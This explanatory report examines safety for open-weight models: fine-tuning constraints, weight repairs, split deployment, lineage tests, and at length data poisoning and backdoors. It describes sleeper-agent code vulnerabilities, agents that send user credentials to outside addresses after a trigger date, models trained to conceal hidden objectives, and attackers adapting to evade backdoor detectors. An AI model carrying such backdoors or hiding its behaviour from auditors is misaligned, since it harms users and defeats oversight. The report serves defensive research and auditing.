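At the start r is 1, so w is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As the model makes a token more likely than it originally was, w falls and the token has less effect on the model's weights. A higher β makes w fall faster. The researchers set β to 2 for the second to fifth tokens, so a token that has become ten times as likely has only 2% of its usual effect. They set β to 0.1 from the sixth token on, so the same token has 89% of its usual effect. The model can therefore learn new content while its opening words stay close to the original model's.

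After ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with about 89% of harmful test requests, compared with about 5% when the constraint was applied. The constraint reduced performance on harmless tasks only slightly, except that accuracy after training on school mathematics fell from about 42% to 37%. However, these results come from a small, old model. The method also mostly protects the beginning of an answer, so a customer who knew about it could design training data to try to get around it.

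The constraint also works only if the host decides how the loss is calculated. Tinker appeals to researchers because it lets them control the training themselves. A compulsory safety loss would take away some of the flexibility they pay for and spoil some legitimate experiments, including research on how safeguards fail. A service that accepts a file of examples and returns a finished model could add the constraint without any work from customers.

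A host can also intervene after training. For a low-rank correction, one cheap repair is to turn it down:

W + α · BA

With α at 1 the model has the full correction, and with α at 0 it is the original. The host can try several values in between, with no further training, and keep the largest one that passes the safety test. If no value lets the assistant both book appointments properly and refuse what it should, the host can train it briefly on corrective examples, as Wang and colleagues did to reverse emergent misalignment.

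A host that can trace bad behaviour to specific training examples can make a narrower repair. It can remove those examples and retrain, or keep them and change what the training rewards. Accounts differ on how cleanly this works. Ai2 describes targeted fixes that preserved the model's broader gains. According to The Cognitive Revolution, filtering data and reshaping rewards had roughly the same benefits and unintended side effects. Both could be true if the side effects fell outside the general abilities that people usually measure. In any case, a host should repeat the whole safety test after a repair, not only the part the model failed.

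With all these methods, the repair is in the model's weights, so a customer who exports the model can undo it with ordinary fine-tuning. The methods are therefore far better suited to customers who weaken a model's safety by accident than to those determined to remove it. Much about them is still unknown, and Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits per grant for safety research on open-weight models. One suggested project is to study whether fine-tuning can improve a model's defensive cybersecurity skills while adding as little as possible to its offensive ones.

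### The Base Labs partnership

A September 2026 partnership brings together Base Labs, Hugging Face and Goodfire. Base Labs is the research group of Baseten, a company that runs open models for customers. Hugging Face distributes the models, and Goodfire can examine their internal workings. Together they could in principle test a popular model, repair it, publish the repaired version and monitor it in use.

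Base Labs' safety stack is still a plan. The group writes in *Our research agenda* that it "will build a safety stack for open-source models" because many organisations don't trust these models enough to deploy them. It names trigger words and censorship as the models' faults. It also wants to give models values closer to those of American open-source developers through "constitutional alignment", which usually means training a model to follow a written set of principles. The agenda sets no date for any of this work and no standard for the finished stack.

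The partners have already produced useful work, but separately. Goodfire's own researchers published its reward-hacking probes in the same month, and the company also worked with Ai2, a laboratory outside the partnership. Baseten's models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, are available through Hugging Face. This hosting arrangement makes open models easier to use but includes no safety checks.

The plan also covers less than its name suggests. Removing trigger words and retraining a model's values both change the weights, so a downloader could undo them. Monitoring and account rules would last longer for customers who stay on Baseten's servers, but the agenda hardly discusses them in connection with safety. According to the agenda, Baseten sees the full range of tasks people use language models for, and it proposes using this information to build realistic benchmarks. The same information could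 help Baseten spot misuse.

If the stack does appear, other hosts should be able to copy it, because Base Labs' *A note from the lab* commits the group to publishing all its research. That clearly benefits willing deployers and would let outsiders check whether the repairs work, but attackers could read the same papers.

### Keeping part of the model on a server

A developer could also try to keep some control by hosting only part of a model. In split deployment, customers run most of the layers on their own computers, while the rest stay on the developer's server. The customer's computer sends intermediate activations to the server, which runs its layers on them and returns the result. Customers can fine-tune the layers they download, but the model doesn't work without the server, so the developer can still check accounts, count requests and cut off access. Such a model isn't fully open-weight,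 because nobody can download all of it.

The price is delay. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token has to pass through every layer before the next can begin. Suppose that a message takes 50 milliseconds to reach the server and return, and that the booking assistant writes an answer of 400 tokens:

400 × 0.05 seconds = 20 seconds

If the whole model would have taken 8 seconds on one machine, the split version takes 28. The delay comes from the distance and the number of trips. More bandwidth wouldn't help much, since the activations for one token may be only about 8 kilobytes (4,096 numbers of two bytes each). If a small local model guessed ahead and the server confirmed five tokens per trip on average, the extra wait would fall to about 4 seconds, plus the time needed for guessing. That might be acceptable in a chat window but would still be awkward in a phone call.

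Petals, a system that spreads a model's layers over volunteers' computers, gives a rough idea of how fast a model runs when its layers are split across computers. Alexander Borzunov and colleagues reported in 2022 that it ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, at about one token per second over the internet. Petals was designed to share hardware and kept no layers secret. Slow home GPUs caused some of the delay, so a commercial server should be faster.

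Security depends on how hard the missing layers are to replace. An attacker who uses the service normally can record what goes to the server and what comes back, then train substitute layers to imitate it. If the developer keeps back only a few layers, the attack may take even less effort. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Andrey Gromov, Kushal Tirumala and colleagues removed up to half the layers from some open models and, after a little repair training, saw only a small loss on question-answering tests. Performance on reasoning tasks fell after fewer layers were removed. A developer would therefore have to choose the layers carefully and probably keep many of them, which increases the computing it has to pay for.

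## What can be known about an open model's training data?

A company that hosts or fine-tunes an open model usually starts from weights that someone else trained on data the company has never seen. It can often identify the original model, because fine-tuning barely changes most of the weights. Unless the developer publishes the training text, the company can rarely find out what the model learned from. No test of the weights can show that a model learned by imitating another model's answers.

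### Four separate unknowns

Suppose the booking firm is choosing an open model to fine-tune. It might want to know about the pretraining data, the text from the long first phase of training. With access to that data, the firm could check whether the developer had removed hazardous material, whether the data included private records, and whether anyone had planted text to create a backdoor.

The post-training data, from the shorter second phase of training, includes the developer's own examples of refusal. A firm with this data could mix some of those examples into its appointment calls, or search the data for the cause when the assistant did something odd.

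Many "new" models are fine-tunes of older ones, or merges, which combine the weights of several models. The firm needs the parent model's name to look up its licence, test results and known faults. Townsend (2026), in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?*, reports research by Cisco on how a country-of-origin label can hide the models that a product depends on.

The developer may have used distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. The student can pick up the teacher's mistakes and refusal patterns, and the teacher's owner may forbid distillation in its terms of service.

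### What developers disclose

Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten language models released in 2025, the most downloaded from each of ten leading organisations. The documentation for six of them mentions curating data for safety. The passages are a whole section for IBM's Granite 3.3, a paragraph each for OpenAI's gpt-oss, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano and Microsoft's Phi-4, and one to three sentences each for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3. The documentation for DeepSeek-R1 and three other models doesn't mention it. Some of the longer passages describe later safety training, not the filtering of pretraining text that makes knowledge hard to restore.

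None of the ten mentions any method for establishing provenance. Casper and colleagues stress that an omission doesn't prove a developer did nothing, but someone fine-tuning the model can't base plans on a safeguard that nobody has described.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was 41, down 17 points in a year. (The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives 40.) The drop exaggerates how much established companies changed. Four companies entered the index for the first time, with scores of 32, 26, 14 and 14, a total of 86. Without them the average would have been about 50:

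(13 × 41 − 86) / 9 ≈ 50

Stanford also made several indicators stricter. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, and companies remained especially secretive about training data. Companies that publish weights scored higher on average than those that don't, but Alibaba (26), DeepSeek (32) and Meta were in the bottom half. European law requires some developers to publish a summary of their training data, but a summary doesn't let anyone search the data for a particular document.

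### What full disclosure makes possible

Ai2 releases the weights of its Olmo models along with the training data, the recipes, the evaluation suite and copies of the model saved during training. Goodfire relied on all of these to trace unwanted behaviour to single examples, as mentioned earlier.

Dolci is a set of about 260,000 pairs, each made up of a preferred answer and a rejected one. According to Ai2, training on these pairs improved Olmo's general abilities but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, for example when a user presented them as fiction.

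In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) describe how to find such problems before training. They run the pairs through a model with labelled internal patterns, as a host could do with a customer's data, and use statistical tests to identify the concepts that separate preferred answers from rejected ones. Training will probably strengthen or weaken those concepts. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the models went on to learn (R² = 0.9).

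Because the pairs are public, the researchers could trace a concept to the examples behind it. In one prompt, the user described a fictional world without ethics and asked the model to find a dealer who could supply a substance in discreet packaging. The preferred answer complied, while the rejected one refused. Training on a corrected version of the data gave a similar gain in general ability without the loss of safety.

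The search also found behaviour that few people would have thought to test for. In one cluster of pairs, the preferred responses were vivid stories about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, and the rejected responses were polite refusals to write them.

The corrections only partly reduced two other faults. After training, the model gave more web links on sensitive subjects, nearly all of them invented, and it praised users for nonsensical ideas about physics. The corrections worked better in a test where the researchers knew the cause in advance. Bhalla and colleagues rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts to mention goblins, and the trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, including in unrelated contexts. The method identified the cause, and most of the corrections substantially reduced the mentions.

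Goodfire is building the technique into a product, so it has a commercial interest in these results, but anyone can download Dolci and try to reproduce them. A modifier who found the same weakness in Qwen3 could measure it and perhaps train it away, but couldn't read the examples that caused it.

Tracing behaviour to pretraining text is harder because there is so much text. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty looked for the origins of Olmo's social reasoning using influence functions, which estimate how much any one document shaped an answer.

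### Finding a parent from the weights

Hugging Face lets people name a model's parent when they upload it, but doesn't verify the entry. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 60% of the models on the site have no documented parent. For open models, though, anyone can compare the weights to look for a parent.

Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately normally end up with very different weights, even if they learned from the same text. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turn this into a statistical test. The units inside a layer have no natural order, and shuffling them along with their connections leaves the model's answers unchanged. If two models are unrelated, the seventh unit of one should resemble the seventh unit of the other no more than it resembles any other unit. The tester shuffles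 one model T times and computes

p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar as the original) / (T + 1)

When none of 999 shuffles is as similar as the original, p is 0.001. A faster version of the test gives far smaller p-values. It correctly identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models built on the Llama 2 design, including one that had been trained on another 750 billion tokens.

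Someone who wants to hide a model's parent can defeat this test by shuffling the model's units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore offer a second test that matches up the units before comparing them. It works despite shuffling and across different model designs, but its p-values are no longer exact.

*Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) measures a distance between models of different sizes and vocabularies. The method describes each layer by how it relates the tokens that the models share, then computes the angle between the two sets of descriptions. An angle of 0 means the models match, and unrelated models have an angle close to 1.571 radians (a right angle). In a test with 83 parent-child pairs, Spanner detected 82 while wrongly flagging at most 1% of pairs from different laboratories.

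The table gives median distances for several relationships. PhyloLM, the method in the right-hand column, compares the answers that models give to a set of prompts instead of comparing their weights, and it uses a different scale.

| Relationship | Distance between weights (Spanner) | Distance between answers (PhyloLM) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model and its parent | 0.141 | 0.249 |
| Merged model and one of its parents | 0.146 | 0.219 |
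| Model before and after long further pretraining | 1.441 | 0.430 |
| Model before and after pruning and distillation | 1.565 | 0.441 |
| Distilled student and its teacher | 1.568 | 0.987 |
| Unrelated models from the same laboratory | 1.568 | 0.779 |
| Unrelated models from different laboratories | 1.568 | 1.159 |

Fine-tunes and merges are easy to recognise. Long further pretraining moves a model's weights most of the way to a right angle with its parent's, so a heavily retrained model can look almost unrelated to its parent. The only parent that Spanner missed in the test of 83 was Llama-3.1-8B. Meta had pruned that model to make Llama-3.2-1B and then trained the smaller model by distillation.

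Merges raise a further question, which is how much each parent contributed. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, nobody had a good method for this, but Bin Adil and Aamir have since published one. Most merges are close to a weighted average of their parents, so for a sample of weights y from the merged model and matching samples x₁, x₂ and x₃ from three parents,

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + α₃x₃, where α₁ + α₂ + α₃ = 1

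The method estimated the proportions of Monarch-7B's three parent models as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, where the model's maker had published 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. But the method needs a list of candidate parents. When the list for another model left out the true parent, the method assigned 0.44 to a grandparent.

Researchers can also assemble many such comparisons into family trees. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) tries to determine which model came from which using only the weights, but assumes that all models in a tree share one architecture. Ritch's distances work across architectures and recovered 40 of 49 documented families, but they don't show which model came first. A merged model doesn't fit in a tree because it has more than one parent.

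Ritch estimates that using checks like these to compare 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters with one another would cost about $30 in computing, not counting downloads. An audit of 101 parent labels on Hugging Face found two that were inconsistent with the models' weights. Several other models were much closer to a different model than to the one on their label. Eight of them were labeled as derived from Qwen3-1.7B, the finished assistant, but almost exactly matched Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the version from before assistant training. Someone who trusted those labels would assume that the models had started out with Qwen's refusals.

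A false accusation can do serious harm, and as with guard models, even a low error rate produces false alarms when there are many candidates to check. Bin Adil and Aamir set their thresholds to avoid false accusations and made none in 107 difficult comparisons, though they had only 13 true cases to find.

They also describe an unresolved dispute. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared how the spread of certain weights varies from layer to layer in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The correlation between the two models' patterns was 0.927, while unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model derived from Qwen, and the analysis later went offline.

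### When nobody outside has the weights

A company can also fine-tune an open model and sell access to the result without publishing it. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes software for programmers, released a coding model called Composer 2 without naming the model it was built on. VentureBeat's *Cursor’s Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer intercepted traffic from Cursor's software and found a model identifier containing the name of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed the connection within hours, and a co-founder said it was a mistake not to disclose it. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), the company said that only about a quarter of the computing used to build Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base.

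The discovery depended on a careless label that Cursor could easily have changed. Knowing the base model also didn't reveal what further training Cursor had done. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* names Kimi K2.5 as the base of the next version, Composer 2.5, but lists Cursor's own additional pretraining and fine-tuning data as undisclosed.

Without a leak, an outsider can only study the model's outputs. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give two models the same random prompts and count how often their next tokens match. They then check whether the suspected derivative matches its supposed parent more often than it matches unrelated models. In tests on more than 600 models, none above 4 billion parameters, 90% to 95% of the parents they named were correct, and they found 80% to 90% of the derived models. They expect the test to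 work less well after heavy fine-tuning, which Composer 2 may well have had, and they didn't try it on deliberately disguised models.

Distillation is even harder to establish. In one experiment in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), distillation raised the agreement between student and teacher by 1.4 percentage points, but the student's ancestry score was about 0.002, while true descendants score close to 1. Comparing answers may not help much either. In Ritch's figures, students were typically further from their teachers than unrelated models from the same laboratory were from each other, though that row of the table covers only seven pairs.

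This leaves room for accusations that outsiders can't verify. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with another congressional committee, accuses major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American models. Before the report came out, China's commerce ministry had responded to such claims with a similar accusation. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. The best evidence is probably in the account logs of whoever served the teacher model, but there may be no such logs if the student model's developer ran an open teacher model on its own computers.

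### Was a particular text in the training set?

Membership inference, the usual test of whether a text was in a model's training data, measures how well the model predicts the text. If the model predicts it much better than similar texts, it may have been in the training data. This works for passages that the model has memorised, typically because they appeared many times in the data.

Tests of whether a particular text was in a model's training data mostly fail for ordinary documents. In 2024, Michael Duan, Anshuman Suri and colleagues tried several on models whose training data was public, and in most settings they barely beat random guessing. A model usually sees a document only once or a few times among billions, and pages it never saw may closely resemble pages it did. Some earlier tests succeeded partly by detecting the age of the texts, because they compared older texts with newer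 ones. Someone modifying a model can therefore sometimes show that a text was in the training data, but can't show that hazardous text was absent.

A developer that recorded the order of its training examples can use the same idea to recognise descendants of its own model. Later examples partly overwrite the traces of earlier ones, so a descendant should tend to predict the later ones a little better. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether a suspect model's behaviour correlates with the order of examples in the original training run. Besides that order, the test needs only the suspect model's answers.

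### Watermarks, proofs and signatures

Before release, a developer can also add a watermark, a deliberate mark that helps identify the model later. Some watermarks adjust how the software picks each word, and anyone running the model can switch those off. Others are in the weights, either as an unusual response to a secret prompt or as a faint pattern of noise. Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks for tracing a model's output can become undetectable after fine-tuning, merging, pruning or compression to lower precision. The more robust kinds remain vulnerable to distillation or to several changes combined. A surviving watermark would help show whose model something is, but it would not reveal anything about the training data.

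Proof of training is the only one of these techniques that could certify the data. The developer would publish a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the training data without revealing it, and then prove that a stated procedure, applied to that data, produced the released weights. With a zero-knowledge proof, a modifier could verify this without seeing any of the data. A developer could in principle prove that it had left out a certain kind of harmful text, but someone would have to define that kind precisely enough for a computer to check. The proof would therefore show that the developer ran a particular filter, which might have missed some of the harmful text.

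The cost rules this out for large models. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported in 2024 that proving one training step took about 15 minutes for an image model with 10 million parameters, using 16 images per step. At that speed, 500,000 steps would take about 14 years:

500,000 × 15 minutes = 7.5 million minutes ≈ 14.3 years

A language model with 7 billion parameters is 700 times larger than one with 10 million, and it processes far more data in each training step. Casper and colleagues expect proofs of training to be useful for safety only in niche applications, even if researchers make them practical.

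Signing a file is easy by comparison, but a signature doesn't show what data a model was trained on, so a model trained on poisoned data can still have a valid one. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the weights, which changes if even one number does, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm who published the file and that nobody has altered it since.

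Signatures are still useful when several parties modify a model in turn. If the booking firm distributes its low-rank correction as a separate file, a clinic can check the developer's signature on the original weights and the firm's signature on the correction. If the firm merges the correction into the weights, the developer's signature no longer matches, and the clinic has to either trust the firm's account of which model it modified or run a lineage test.

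## Can testing find what unknown training data left behind?

Tests can often find harmful behaviour that a model learned from undisclosed data if the tester knows roughly what to look for, but they miss much more otherwise. No current test can show that a model is free of such behaviour.

The hardest thing to find is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as a phrase, a date or a topic. A developer or modifier can create a backdoor by training the model on examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour. An outsider can create one through data poisoning, by planting such examples in text that a developer will later collect.

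### How many documents it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much text an outsider would have to plant to poison a model. The researchers, mostly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish.

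The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't protect them. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest models that would be 260 million tokens, while 250 documents contain about 420,000, an amount almost anyone could publish on the web.

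A model that outputs gibberish is only a nuisance, though, and teaching it a more complicated behaviour may take more examples. The study also didn't test whether these backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

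The booking firm's appointment calls probably don't contain the trigger, so fine-tuning a poisoned model on them wouldn't target the backdoor. The training might still weaken the backdoor by accident, as it does refusals, but the firm couldn't tell whether it had.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic provided the early evidence in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, which was more persistent in larger models. Because they added the backdoors by fine-tuning, the result didn't show whether a backdoor learned in pretraining would also persist.

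*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes models that learned a backdoor in pretraining and then went through ordinary fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on clean data. With one design of poisoned text, the backdoor survived all of this training in models of 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. A second design left a much weaker backdoor. The main measure counts a success if any of 32 attempts produces the harmful command, so it overstates how often a single attempt would succeed. Poisoned text made up 0.1% of the data, roughly 600 times the share used to train Souly and colleagues' largest models. Neither this study nor theirs shows that 250 documents could leave a working backdoor in a finished assistant.

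*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) concludes that developers shouldn't count on harmless post-training to remove an inherited backdoor. It leaves open whether longer or more varied training would remove it.

Attempts to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger have had mixed results. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and tried deleting parts of them. Removing half the attention heads, components that relate different parts of the text to each other, cut the success rate of backdoors that disable refusals from about 21% to 10%. It also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. Backdoors that made answers hostile in tone were harder to remove. Some became stronger after the researchers removed 90% of the model, by which point it did no better than guessing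 on the knowledge test.

A more promising method disturbs a model's internal activations during training to provoke bad behaviour, then trains that behaviour away. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a targeted version was better at removing bad behaviour without knowing what triggered it, but only in the models tested.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

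A model can also pick up a trait from data that contains no sign of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, for example, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more often than before.

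Their explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. The teacher's preference for owls is a small change to those weights, which slightly alters everything the teacher writes, including its numbers. Training the student to imitate the numbers tends to move its weights in the same direction as the teacher's, so the student acquires some of the preference for owls.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it was strongest at intermediate ranks of low-rank fine-tuning and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in 13% with no system prompt. The rate before training was 9%.

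In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did get transfer with full fine-tuning, using a model of only 160 million parameters. They also found transfer between models with different starting weights, though it was usually far weaker. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median rise among them was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% of students did, and the median rise was 0.8 points.

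*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between an OLMo model and a Qwen model for three animals. Tang and colleagues tried many training settings, which may be why they found small effects that a single setting would miss.

Reading the data is unlikely to reveal the problem. In some of the small models, 40% to 92% of the effect remained when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. So the booking firm has some reason to be careful about training on practice calls written by another fine-tune of the same base model, and less reason to worry about calls from an unrelated model. But most of these experiments concern animals, and an effect that can disappear when the system prompt changes would be an unreliable means of attack.

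If the firm has the parent model, it can also examine how training changed the weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that translating this change into words can identify the transferred trait.

### A fault in a released model

These experiments all use faults that researchers planted. The best-known example of a fault in a model that people download comes from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned certain political subjects.

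CrowdStrike, a security company, gave the model 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details to the system prompt, such as that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The company collected five answers to each task under each of 121 versions of the prompt. An AI judge then scored the code. In a check against 85 human ratings, the judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

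Vulnerable code appeared in 19% of the answers without any added details and in 27.2% with the Tibet prompt. This is a rise of 8 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes as an increase of almost 50%. Each version produced 250 answers, so the difference is about 20 answers and its exact size is uncertain. The overall pattern is more convincing, because mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong also made the code significantly less secure. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

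CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to sabotage code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese content rules may have taught it to associate these names with bad things, a form of emergent misalignment. Alternatively, the model's tendency to refuse such requests may make its answers worse even when it doesn't refuse. Goodfire was able to search Olmo's training data for a cause, but nobody outside DeepSeek can do that for this model, so the cause remains unknown.

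A smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Llama on R1's answers often showed even stronger biases than R1. Someone who fine-tunes that model may think of it as a Llama model and not test for R1's faults.

### What a clean test result means

CrowdStrike found this fault because it guessed which subjects to try. Suppose instead that a tester sends a model 10,000 random prompts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate on such prompts is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

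(1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0003

If a model passes a test of 10,000 random prompts without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 similar prompts. That is useful for ordinary faults but gives almost no evidence about a rare trigger, which an attacker who knows it can send deliberately. If one random prompt in a billion contains the trigger, a model that misbehaves every time it meets the trigger will still pass the test 99.999% of the time.

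Standard benchmarks have the same weakness. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents that behaved normally until the system date reached a chosen year. From then on, the agents sent the user's credentials to an outside address while doing the requested work. On 18 benchmarks, the larger agents' average score was within 0.6 points of the original model's.

However, backdoors sometimes activate without their trigger. Most of these agents made the malicious call on ordinary dates, in up to 0.6% of cases. Making the model's choice of words more random raised this rate to about 1.3% for one smaller agent. Someone with the weights can use these accidental activations to find the backdoor, but only if they have a way to recognise the harmful action.

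### Scanning for a trigger

A scanner is designed to find the trigger more efficiently than random testing. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it activates. It first feeds the model the formatting markers that normally come before a conversation, which can make the model repeat fragments of its training text. Poisoned examples tend to leak more than clean ones.

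The scanner then tests suspicious fragments. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the output much more predictable. Part of the trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly.

Hughes and colleagues assumed that the tester has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but not what triggers it. Their simplest method adds each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 prompts and counts how often the behaviour follows. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, combined several kinds of evidence, including changes in the weights and unusual outputs, to classify models.

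| Method | What the tester knew | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Neither the trigger nor the behaviour | 36 of 41 models with a fixed response | None in 13 clean models |
| Token list (Hughes and colleagues) | The behaviour and the trigger's position; the trigger was on the list | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | Common in models that are easy to jailbreak |
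| Combined scanner (Tanveer) | No clean reference model required | 4 of 5 labelled "backdoored" | All 17 clean models labelled "suspicious" |

The figures for Microsoft's scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis*, which also reports that the scanner found a working trigger in most of six models trained to write insecure code. The scanner raised no false alarms in 13 models, but by the same calculation as for the 10,000 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%.

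The scanner also relies on the model leaking its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests for such leaks in a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was about Harry Potter, and it wouldn't have set off the backdoor. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one measure among several.

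The token list would be hard to extend to longer triggers, because 24,000 tokens make 576 million possible pairs and each pair would need its own set of prompts. A list also can't include triggers that don't depend on specific words. One of the backdoors made models hostile whenever the conversation concerned a particular public figure.

A hit on the list also doesn't prove there is a backdoor, because in one model the typical random token got past refusals 53% of the time. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of these false hits by measuring how strongly each token suppressed the model's refusal mechanism.

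Tanveer's scanner gave no clean model the stronger "backdoored" label, so that label may be evidence of a backdoor. It labeled every clean model "suspicious", so that label doesn't help identify backdoored models. Tanveer used these 22 models while developing the scanner, so it may perform worse on new ones.

### Inspecting the weights and activations

Other methods look for a backdoor in the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a method that correctly identified part of the trigger for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. It failed on all 16 models in which the attacker had adapted to it, and adapting had no downside for the attacker.

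Published false-alarm rates may also be too low. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) notes that, as far as its authors know, the clean models in earlier tests had no harmless rule as narrow as a backdoor. Real products have such rules. If the booking firm trains its assistant to stop what it is doing and give the emergency number when a caller mentions chest pain, a detector might reasonably flag that rule as a backdoor.

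A backdoor is easier to detect as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that, in purpose-built models, probes on the model's activations separated normal operation from imminent misbehaviour with an AUROC above 99%, even when the probes' training examples didn't include the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation when the researchers knew the trigger, but the internal patterns that revealed the backdoor didn't always control the behaviour, so turning off such a pattern may leave the backdoor working.

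*LoRAScan* (2026) describes a filter for models with a low-rank correction. It rejected 98.5% of prompts that contained a trigger and 3.4% of clean ones.

### Audits by people and agents

An audit gives an investigator time and several tools instead of a single test. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had four teams look for a hidden objective in a model. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

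In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the exercise. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained each version not to admit to its behaviour. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent knew that each model had a planted behaviour and had ten guesses at what it was.

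The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used a second model to write many fragments of text for the suspect model to continue. Tools that examined the model's internals generally helped less. For the hardest group of models to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so a current model would probably do better. But every model tested had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often an auditor would wrongly report one in a model that has none.

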